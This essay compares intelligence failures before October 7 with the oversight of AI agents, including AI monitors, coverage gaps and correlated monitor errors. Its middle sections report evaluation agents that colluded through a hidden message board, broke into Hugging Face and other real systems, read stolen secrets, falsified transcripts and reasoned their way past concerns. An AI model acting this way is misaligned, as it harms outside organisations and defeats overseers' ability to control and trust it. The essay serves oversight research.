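Beginning in 2016 and 2017, Israeli officers received information about a plan to break through the defences of the Gaza Division, which guards the border, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*. They called the plan "Jericho Wall". In 2018 the military issued instructions to study the threat but began no significant operational work on it. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that military intelligence obtained a much more detailed version in May 2022. Southern Command, the headquarters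 responsible for Gaza, had prepared for a worst case of several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points, and the new version described a larger assault than that.

Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described forces that Hamas hoped to build, not an attack it was ready to carry out. The military's Operations Directorate discussed it twice in 2022 and sent no reinforcements. That November, a Southern Command document of about 60 pages gave one page to the possibility of a large attack above ground, described as a "raid" and not an "invasion". The people who wrote this summary had read the original plan, but they still obscured the warning. A program summarizing the Southern Command document would probably have kept the word "raid" or dropped the page.

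Two or three junior members of military intelligence disagreed. One of them, known publicly as V., worked in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. Shortly before the attack, V. pointed out in an email quoted by the American defence research institute IDA that Hamas had practised the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". A senior officer had dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

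In September 2023 the military set up "red teams", groups whose job is to challenge accepted views, to reconsider whether Hamas was deterred. At the end of the month they largely agreed that it was. A second opinion adds little when it relies on the same assumptions as the first, and the same may be true of a second language model trained on the same reports.

On the night before the attack, Israeli intelligence detected five signs of unusual Hamas activity and disregarded them, according to an Israel365 News report on the military's inquiry. One sign was that Hamas members had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards. In a phone discussion at three in the morning, the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, repeated two mistaken assumptions about why Hamas had raised its alert level, Ynet reports. The attack began about three and a half hours later.

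Better software might have helped some of the senior officers who reviewed the plan in its last year and did not know that Israel had discovered its core in 2018. People familiar with the discussions told Ynet that Southern Command might have asked for more troops if its commanders had known that Hamas had been developing the plan for five or six years. A search by meaning could have shown the officers both versions together, if they had access to both and somebody thought to search. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, did not learn of the plan until after the attack.

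### What the inquiries blamed

In November 2025 a committee led by a retired general, Sami Turgeman, reported on the quality of 25 internal investigations by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), after interviewing about 80 officials. According to Israel National News, it concluded that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence, and that professional analysis of what the IDF held could have led to an alert. The committee gave six causes, none of which was software: a false picture of the threat from Hamas, the failure of intelligence to understand that threat and warn of it, the neglect of Jericho Wall, a poor organizational culture, a long-standing gap between the threats the IDF defined and its preparations, and bad decisions on the last night.

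The evidence on prior belief is the strongest. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, found that Israel had thought Hamas wanted to inflame the West Bank rather than invade from Gaza, and had expected any major attack to come from several fronts (summarized in Michigan Public, 2025). These beliefs were widespread and lasted for years. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph, quoted in Ynet's *50 years and one day*, said that many people in military intelligence warned of an attack before the 1973 war but their chief ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong.

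Senior officers' belief that rockets were the main danger also affected what Israel collected, as most intelligence resources went to that threat. The Turgeman committee found that collection in Gaza followed a narrow model that prevented effective alerts, Ynet reports. This is compatible with its view that there was enough intelligence for a warning, because the IDF could have acted on what it had, and wider collection might still have made the danger harder to dismiss.

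Commanders made separate mistakes. The committee criticized the General Staff for preparing too little, the Operations Directorate for neglecting the possibility of a surprise war, and the Gaza Division for failing to raise its alert level despite having critical information. They could have avoided most of these failures without knowing the date of the attack, and a force that was ready for a surprise would have needed less warning.

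The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists "overreliance on technological surveillance" among the findings of the IDF's February 2025 inquiry, and the Shin Bet found that Israel had overestimated the strength of the border barrier. In July 2026 Roni Numa, the retired general investigating Jericho Wall, said he was shocked that serious people in some units had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture (Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened*).

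This evidence is too narrow to support some people's conclusion that machines missed the attack. Trusting a fence too much is different from relying on a program to interpret messages. Numa described what some people believed software could do, but in his published remarks he did not identify a conversation that software had mistranslated or a warning that it had lost. The soldiers who watched the border cameras noticed signs of Hamas's preparations well before the attack, so in their case the technology supplied useful evidence and the failure came afterwards. Numa's concern is still reasonable, because an agency that replaced its Arabic experts with software would have fewer people like V.

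These conclusions are provisional. The IDF appointed its own investigators, and they did not examine decisions by political leaders. On 4 October 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, declared the IDF's investigations concluded and gave V. a certificate of appreciation, according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026). Three days later, on the third anniversary of the attack, Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry. Helm (2026) reported in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that critics of the government worried that evidence was disappearing in the meantime.

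### Whether machine reading can keep up

The best argument for optimism is that machine reading can grow alongside machine collection. Until recently, agencies could read more only by hiring people, and hiring could not keep pace with new drone cameras. Now an agency can buy more computing power when it buys more sensors. Whitworth made a similar case when he called 2025 "the year of AI" for the NGA and said it was developing AI standards to keep pace with data from space (ExecutiveGov's *NGA Developing AI Standards to Manage Growing Space Data*). DefenseScoop's *Too much data, too few analysts* adds that leaders want faster assessments, which people alone would struggle to provide.

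Software also keeps the reporting threshold its operators set, whereas human searchers become reluctant to report targets that are rare. And because companies can sell software, contractors who lobby for the next satellite can also lobby for a program to analyse the images. The incentives that have favoured collection may therefore begin to favour processing too.

Optimists are probably right that machines can translate messages, count vehicles and search archives. Shortages of readers like the one that left Japanese naval messages untranslated in 1941 may become rare. Machines are less likely to solve the problems of judging what messages mean and getting a busy person to believe the judgement.

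One objection is that more drafts will reach the same few readers. Suppose software lets analysts write 400 assessments a day instead of 40, but the president still reads only eight. The share he sees falls from one in five to one in 50, so whoever chooses the eight, whether a person or a program, has far more chances to leave out the one that matters. Output can grow quickly. NGA says its geography office made 60 years' worth of products in a single year, though it did not say how much of this was due to AI. But a minister has to read a warning before acting on it, whereas maps can go straight into navigation systems.

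Opponents can also use the same technology to produce noise. If an enemy in the worked example sent enough fake messages to add 100,000 flags a day, reviewers who opened flags at random would find about one true target every nine days. Ranking might not help, because the enemy would write the fakes to score highly. An agency could respond with more software, since reading a fake by machine costs no more than writing one. But reading is not enough if the fakes look genuine. The agency would need other evidence, such as which telephone sent a message and whether its owner exists, and an enemy would find that harder to invent in bulk.

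This argument is still largely theoretical, but Hamas created misleading signs in 2023 without any such technology. It held mass protests along the border fence, and Israeli investigators later determined that the protests had been cover for placing explosives. Israel had seen the crowds and had asked a red team to interpret them.

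## What AI companies recorded in 2026 and when they noticed it

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests. Both companies had kept detailed records of what the agents did, but OpenAI took days to notice the break-ins and Anthropic took months. These delays are harder to blame on a shortage of readers than those of 1941 and 2009, because software could have read the records as the agents produced them.

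The tests, called evaluations, measured how well AI models could find and exploit security weaknesses. Each agent left a transcript of its actions and its "chain of thought", the text in which a model reasons before acting.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of its systems while looking for ways to pass a test called ExploitGym. Researchers from two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were not supposed to communicate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

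The technical report OpenAI published in August shows that its staff had several earlier chances to notice a problem. On 12 May an agent in training left a note for other agents on an internal service meant for installing software, and others began using the service as a message board. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

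On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

On 4 July the agents' heavy activity made the service fail. After another alert the next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and repaired the weaknesses they had found. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. One team had seen the board about 40 days earlier, and other responders had seen it eight days earlier.

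The board was handled much like the Phoenix memorandum in 2001, which several people read without anyone becoming responsible for what it implied. OpenAI does not explain the advice of 27 June. Responders may have expected strange network activity from agents whose task was to hack software, and so mistaken a real signal for noise.

OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much blame its staff deserve. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary released the same day, says they "should" have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

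All three judgements came after the attack. Neither OpenAI document gives the number of other alerts that responders handled in those weeks, so outsiders cannot tell how much the 27 June alert stood out. But the discovery on 5 July that agents had administrator-level control of a company's internal service would have been alarming on any day.

Stopping the run in June might only have postponed the attack. In July, when it had much stronger evidence, OpenAI restarted its evaluations within two days, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. A pause would have helped only if staff had used it to investigate why the agents were cooperating, as well as to repair the software.

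### From the attack to the alert

Before the incident, OpenAI used AI models to read other models' chains of thought and flag suspicious behaviour. These monitors covered many of its major training runs and most of its internal coding work. They did not run on the evaluations that led to the attack, so the agents' records accumulated during the attack without this check.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on 16 July Hugging Face announced it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

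At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual use of internal accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including security credentials, and gained deeper control of OpenAI's own research systems.

The alert concerned those systems and not Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server. Each company had held part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker within a day of comparing it.

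The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, so OpenAI took a little over eight days to get an alert and about nine to make the connection. It noticed only because the agents had gone on to attack its own systems. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

### How much reading it would have taken

The number of messages was a serious problem for later investigators. Reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take one person about 580 hours, or 73 eight-hour days. METR's three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as "often-unreliable", and used about $400,000 in computing credits.

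Noticing that something was wrong would have taken much less reading. METR estimates that by the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board related to the attack, so a random sample of five would have had about a 99% chance of including at least one such item (1 − 0.4⁵). Even a harmless message was a warning sign, because these agents were not supposed to be exchanging messages at all. By contrast, in the worked example with ten targets among a million items, a random sample of 1,000 would usually contain none.

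Someone had to know the board existed to sample it, though, but could have checked transcripts without knowing about it. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. If there were 50,000, about 2.4% used the board, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have included at least one of those agents about 91% of the time. One person could not have read 100 of these long transcripts quickly, but a monitor could have.

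OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI says that, during the investigation, it used hindsight to make its monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on this incident is weak evidence of how it would perform on others.

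A monitor also needs accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, because they wrongly believed that the test's scoring software would check how they reached their answers. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. Both findings can be true if OpenAI keeps separate logs that the agents cannot alter, but a reviewer who relied on the transcripts alone could have been misled.

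### Three months of unread transcripts at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discovered its incidents after OpenAI announced its own on 21 July. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and stopped all such evaluations the same day, after finding some in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organizations' systems. It notified the three organizations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

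Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet because a third party had misconfigured the test environment. The monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse was not in place during these tests. Evidence of the earliest incident, from April, went unnoticed for about three months. In a letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

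A critic wrote the letter, but the dates support it. A backlog is unlikely to explain the delay, because the company found all three incidents within two days of starting to look.

The reviewers may have found them quickly because they knew from OpenAI's announcement what to look for. Hacking is normal in a transcript of a hacking test, but these transcripts were alarming because the targets were real. According to the letter, one model, Mythos 5, correctly reasoned that its planned action would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A person reading the same transcript in April could have made the same mistake if they believed the test environment was sealed.

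According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic blamed the break-ins on a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These causes help explain why the break-ins happened, but not why the company took three months to notice the first one.

### Where the evidence stopped

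The table sorts the evidence by the four kinds of miss. None of it fits the first kind, in which the evidence was never collected, although METR's data left out a small fraction of the agents' communication.

| Evidence | Where it stopped | Part that volume played |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sighting of the message board in late May | Not delivered to the leaders of the July response | None reported |
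| OpenAI's alert of 27 June | Read but misjudged | None reported |
| Agents' control of an OpenAI service, found on 5 July | Acted on, but not joined to the earlier sightings | Heavy activity helped to reveal it |
| OpenAI's records of the attack, 8–13 July | Collected but not read in time | Not shown |
| Anthropic's transcripts, from April | Collected but not read in time | Not shown |

The last two rows look most like overload, but neither company has said that its staff or software fell behind. OpenAI had monitors that could read transcripts but had not applied them to these tests. Volume may have contributed indirectly, because monitoring every run costs money and a company with fewer runs might have covered them all. OpenAI says it is now using significantly more computing power for monitoring, but does not give cost as the reason for the earlier gap.

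### What the companies now monitor

OpenAI has published some figures on its monitoring of internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that over five months the monitor examined tens of millions of the agents' sessions and sent people about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them triggered by deliberate tests. It raised no alerts at the highest level, and less than 0.1% of the coding traffic was outside its coverage. OpenAI's August summary describes the coverage more loosely, as a "significant majority" of internal coding use.

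About seven alerts a day is few enough for people to read, and some of the cases were useful. In one, an agent tried to get round its restrictions before eventually complying. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour and rewrote them, which reduced similar incidents but did not end them.

People see only the sessions the monitor flags, so the figures do not show how many serious cases it missed. High coverage of coding also did not help in July, when the agents were taking part in evaluations. A company can monitor 99.9% of one activity and none of another, so a coverage figure is informative only if it includes everything the agents do.

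OpenAI has since extended the requirement. It must now monitor the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, uses tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning. For models in the class of Astra, a more capable successor, the requirement applies whenever they use tools.

OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. The monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is working on software that would stop an evaluation if nobody responded.

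On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run with a severe alert should stop unless staff can show it is safe. The change makes sense when a pause does little harm compared with a break-in. The minister in the depot case should close the depot on fairly weak evidence for the same reason.

The rule will be hard to sustain if there are many false alarms. If the monitor examined a million runs a day and wrongly raised a severe alert for one in 100,000, staff would have ten false alarms a day to investigate, taking five hours at 30 minutes each. At a rate of one in 1,000, they would have 1,000 false alarms and 500 hours of work a day, and managers would soon want to make the monitor less sensitive. Neither of OpenAI's August documents gives a false-alarm rate.

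Anthropic has added real-time monitoring and stronger isolation for its tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). ITPro reports that the company has also temporarily moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and plans an independent review with METR. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic warned that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance.

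### Code that fewer people read

Ordinary software work provides clearer evidence that volume has reduced how much people read. Programmers usually submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague can review before they are merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

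In early 2025, before the goal was set, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3. Total pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests that received | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
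| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

People did more reviewing, even though they commented on a smaller share of pull requests. If the earlier shares applied in early 2025, the number of pull requests with a person's written comments rose about 1.7 times (3.1 × 21/39), while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11). The median change also grew from 35 lines of code to 61.

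The company reduced its overall delays by letting a growing share of changes merge without waiting for a person's review. Changes that did receive a person's comments stayed slow for longer. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from the first work to merging. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, nor did they do disproportionately more bug fixing after submitting code written by AI. But these measures miss unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The researchers had only coarse data on which fix followed which change, so they could have missed serious problems. The company was also an unusually enthusiastic user of AI with no limit on spending, and a more cautious company might have kept more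 human review.

Public code projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of popular projects, reports that 61% of pull requests written by AI agents had no recorded review. Agents also wrote about 72% of the review comments on agent-written pull requests. Some people may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody read is probably lower than 61%.

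*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations working on AI and found that human review generally declined as signs of automation increased. People typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests that showed signs of AI use than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few very active developers rather than a general habit of reviewing AI code less.

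## Which lessons carry over to overseeing AI-run organizations

The directors of a company staffed mainly by AI agents would be in a similar position to a minister who depends on an intelligence agency. In both cases a few people rely on far more records than they can read, and only a tiny share of those records concern anything serious enough to need their attention. The main difference is that an agency collects its records from enemies who are trying to hide, while a company's records come from agents whose instructions, computers and permissions it provides.

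Some lessons from intelligence are less relevant to companies because a company can label, search and repeat its AI agents' work, which should prevent many failures caused by volume. It has much less of an advantage over an intelligence agency when people hold wrong expectations, leave responsibility unclear or trust a summary too much.

Few writers have compared intelligence failures with AI oversight in detail. Delegation Risk Framework's *Intelligence Community Failures*, an unsigned web page, compares AI models that check other models with agencies that check one another's assessments. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 16 American agencies seemed to independently support the belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. But they shared assumptions based on his programmes of the 1990s, and several repeated claims from one unreliable source, known as Curveball. The page estimates,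 without explanation, that the 16 agencies were equivalent to only one or two independent sources. It also claims that shared assumptions appear in every major intelligence failure. Even if that is true, the claim leaves out other causes, such as the FBI's shortage of analysts in 2001.

The page contains little about the volume of records, so that part of the comparison is pieced together from separate evidence about intelligence agencies and AI companies. The case against the comparison is pieced together the same way, because it is hard to find published work that rejects the comparison.

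### Thirty thousand agents and a hundred reviewers

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a November METR report that found human researchers were still in control. Anthropic is not yet an AI-run organization, then, but its figures give an idea of the scale of one.

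Suppose each of the 30,000 agents produces 100 records a day and 100 reviewers each read 70. All these figures except the number of agents are invented. The reviewers read 7,000 of 3 million records a day, about 0.23%. If 30 of each day's records show something serious, reviewers who choose at random will find one about every two weeks.

Software with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 30,000 records, over four times as many as the reviewers can read. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions. In every case, there are 30 serious records a day, and reviewers open flags in random order and recognize every serious record they open.

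| Assumption changed | Flags a day | Share reviewers can read | Serious records found a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 23% | 6.3 |
| 1,000 records per agent | 300,000 | 2.3% | 0.6 |
| 300 reviewers | 30,000 | 70% | 19 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 3,000 | 100% | 27 |

Cutting the software's false-alarm rate by 90% helps more than tripling the number of reviewers. The reviewers can read every flagged record only if that rate is below about 0.23%, which is also the share of all records they could read without the software.

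Anthropic's real system produces more records but flags a smaller share of them. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, after the agents have acted. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts this at one or two in every 1,000, which implies a total of 50–100 million transcripts a week. The flagged transcripts come to about 14,000 a day, twice what the 100 reviewers in the invented example could read. Additional software reviews them and passes about 50 a week to people.

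*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calculates from these figures that people review about one in a million transcripts of agents' activity, or fewer. It estimates that OpenAI sends between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding runs to people.

Two people could review fifty cases a week even if each took an hour, so there should not be a large backlog. But they would see only the cases the software passes on. If 200 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts were serious, they would miss at least 150, however carefully they read the 50 they received.

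Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts of harmful behaviour. Anthropic reports how often the monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts reach a person. If a monitor flagged 90% of them and two later filters each kept 80% of what they received, only about 58% would reach a person.

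Some activity may also escape the monitors. According to a blog post at ai.rud.is (2026) summarizing Anthropic's August risk report, one monitor read all of a certain kind of output from common agent software, while others sampled 25%, 5%, 0.2% or 0.02% of different kinds of traffic. The post adds that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring. In September Anthropic said that a monitor checked every action by agents on its main platform before they carried it out. The two accounts probably describe different monitors, so full coverage of actions on one platform does not mean that software checks everything Anthropic's agents do.

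### What a company can do that an agency cannot

A company can require its AI agents to record what task they are doing, who assigned it and which computers they contact, whereas an intelligence agency cannot make its enemy put a case number on every message. Simple software could then list every connection to an unapproved computer without judging what anyone meant. It could also link all the records of one task, which the FBI's database failed to do with Hasan's messages.

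The analyst in the depot case had only one ambiguous text and could not ask the sender to write it again. A company can question an agent about something odd, although the answer may be false. It can also restart the agent from the same point and see what it does. If the agent misbehaves in 5% of such runs, 60 runs have about a 95% chance of showing the misbehavior at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The test is less informative if the agent behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested.

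Managers can also slow agents down until reviewers catch up, or stop them, whereas the minister could close the depot but not postpone the raid. On Anthropic's main platform, the monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or about one in 47,000. It usually checked an action within seconds, so most work could continue with little delay.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They treat steering an agent as a separate form of oversight from monitoring it live or auditing its work afterwards. They also argue that having a person watch is not enough, because agents act quickly across many systems and a small mistake can spread.

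A company can add AI agents to read records as fast as it adds agents to do the work. Blogs of War's *Addressing Intelligence Failures* similarly predicts that AI will eventually remove or reduce many of the points where people in intelligence work become overwhelmed. The argument is stronger for a company, because a company decides how many agents to run and what their records look like.

Machine readers can also search old records. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts after its summer incidents and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It had already disclosed three incidents, and in August it found a fourth, in which a model had gained access to outside systems in January. Human readers could not have examined so many transcripts in a few weeks. But the discovery came about seven months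 after the event, so the scan is better evidence that a company can investigate past incidents than that it can give timely warnings.

Such searches depend on what the company has kept. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that turned off the blocking of dangerous biological content and stopped the system from recording flags or sending them to reviewers. Because the raw transcripts still existed, Anthropic could later have Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had written in the affected chats, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

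### When agents write the summaries

Intelligence agencies rarely rely on an enemy to summarize its own activities, but the people in charge of an AI company may learn about one agent's work from another agent. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, agents already summarize, filter and analyze the results of tests on AI models, and generate the data and environments for those tests. A director who relies on an agent's summary may therefore know less about the company than an intelligence agency with a reliable photograph of a missile site knows about its enemy.

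AI agents sometimes mislead people about their work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and used some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But METR found no case in which an agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs. Companies therefore have an important advantage over intelligence agencies, whose enemies send coded messages or stop using their radios. The list can't include cases that agents hid too well for anyone to find.

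Outside reviewers could reduce dependence on internal summaries. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several other organizations inside the company, with access comparable to its own staff's. These evaluators could sample transcripts that no summary mentions. But they would probably need AI to read any large number of them, and that AI might have the same weaknesses as the company's own monitors.

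### When the readers share a blind spot

A second reader helps most when it notices things the first one misses. Copies of one model that receive the same instructions and records are likely to overlook many of the same things. Models with different names may also be more similar than they appear.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in 568 forecasts. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it remained high after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. That comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research, and because an outcome that surprises everybody makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

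Two other studies found shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. They did so more often if they were accurate, came from the same developer or had the same underlying design. Some of this agreement may arise because accurate models prefer wrong answers that are nearly right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that adjusts for the agreement accuracy alone would produce, and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

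Correlated mistakes can make a second monitor much less useful. Suppose that two monitors each miss a share *p* of serious events and that the correlation between their misses is *r*. The share that both miss is

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are uncorrelated, both will miss the same attack only 1% of the time. That rises to 2.8% with a correlation of 0.2 and to 7.9% with a correlation of 0.77, at which point the second monitor catches only about a fifth of what the first one missed. The 0.77 figure comes from forecasting by models that companies have since replaced, so the correlation between current monitors may differ. A company could measure the correlation for its own monitors by testing them on synthetic attacks.

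Even without a different model, a company may get a better check of an agent's work by showing it to a fresh copy of the same model than by asking the agent to check itself. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct an error in their own text but corrected the same error when it came from somebody else. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across the models tested and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The copy would still share any gaps in the model's knowledge.

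The strength of the monitors matters too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which agents did assigned tasks and sometimes also pursued a hidden one, while another model tried to detect when they did. The relative strength of the two models affected the monitor's accuracy. A company may therefore be unable to make up for weak monitors by running more of them, and it will not have a stronger model to watch its strongest agents.

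The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a retrospective analysis which found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai. Those bugs had already escaped the checks in use at the time, so they were probably harder than average to find. Catching a third of them would be valuable, but the rest would still have reached users.

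Analysts or monitors that work independently can still make the same mistake if they share a false expectation. Delegation Risk Framework recounts that before the 1973 war, Israeli intelligence believed Egypt would not attack without air superiority, which required long-range bombers it did not have. Egypt instead protected its troops with anti-aircraft missiles and disguised its preparations as exercises. Similarly, monitors with different designs could all mistake a real attack by an AI agent for part of a test if a company told them that the agent was working in a sealed test environment.

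### The price of slowing down

A company's power to stop its agents is useful only if managers are willing to use it. Human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder, which explains this with Amdahl's law. The law describes how the part of a job that does not get faster limits the speed of the whole. If human review takes a share *s* of a project's time and AI makes everything else *k* times faster, the whole project becomes

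1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

times faster. With *s* at 10% and *k* at 20, the project is about 6.9 times faster, and review now takes 69% of the remaining time. Without review, it would be about 22 times faster than before. The reviewers are working as fast as they always did, but they have become expensive to wait for, especially if a competitor does not wait.

The November METR report described by The Indian Express found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in AI capabilities at Anthropic. So review may have been slowing the company less by then, perhaps because machines were doing more of the reviewing.

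Stopping one suspicious agent for an hour loses about a 30,000th as much work as stopping every agent, so managers can justify doing it on weak evidence. But if the evidence suggests that the agents are cooperating, stopping one may do little good, and managers must decide whether to stop many more and lose much more work.

### Six lessons from intelligence

The lesson about unread backlogs carries over partly. Machine readers should make it less common for records to wait a long time for a first reading. But a company can still leave some activity unmonitored, and software can dismiss a serious record without any person knowing. Reading the records later is also slow. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the on-site investigation of the Hugging Face attack took three times as long as planned. The advice to collect less does not carry over, because throwing away records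 would make such investigations harder without making the agents any safer. A company whose monitors fall behind should run fewer agents or buy more monitoring.

The lesson about weak precision carries over fully. When targets are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, whether the records describe an enemy or a company's own agents. But a company can often check a flag easily, by inspecting the agent's files or running the agent again, so it can tolerate lower precision than an intelligence agency can.

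**The lesson about unconnected warnings partly carries over.** Common labels should make it easier to connect records of the same task, user or computer, but they help less if the important pattern involves many tasks that each look harmless. Mint reports that Anthropic designed its monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. The published figures do not show how well this works. People must also pass on what the software finds, and OpenAI's responders in July did not know what another team had seen in May.

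The lesson about unclear ownership carries over fully. The FBI's offices in San Diego and Washington each expected the other to look for Hasan's later messages. Two teams at a company can make the same mistake even when the record is perfectly labelled. The risk may be greater when a contractor builds the environment agents work in, as happened in all four of Anthropic's incidents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that outside evaluators could check whether flags reach the right reviewers in time to prevent harm. This would help show whether anyone is responsible in practice, though the results could soon be out of date because companies keep changing their monitoring.

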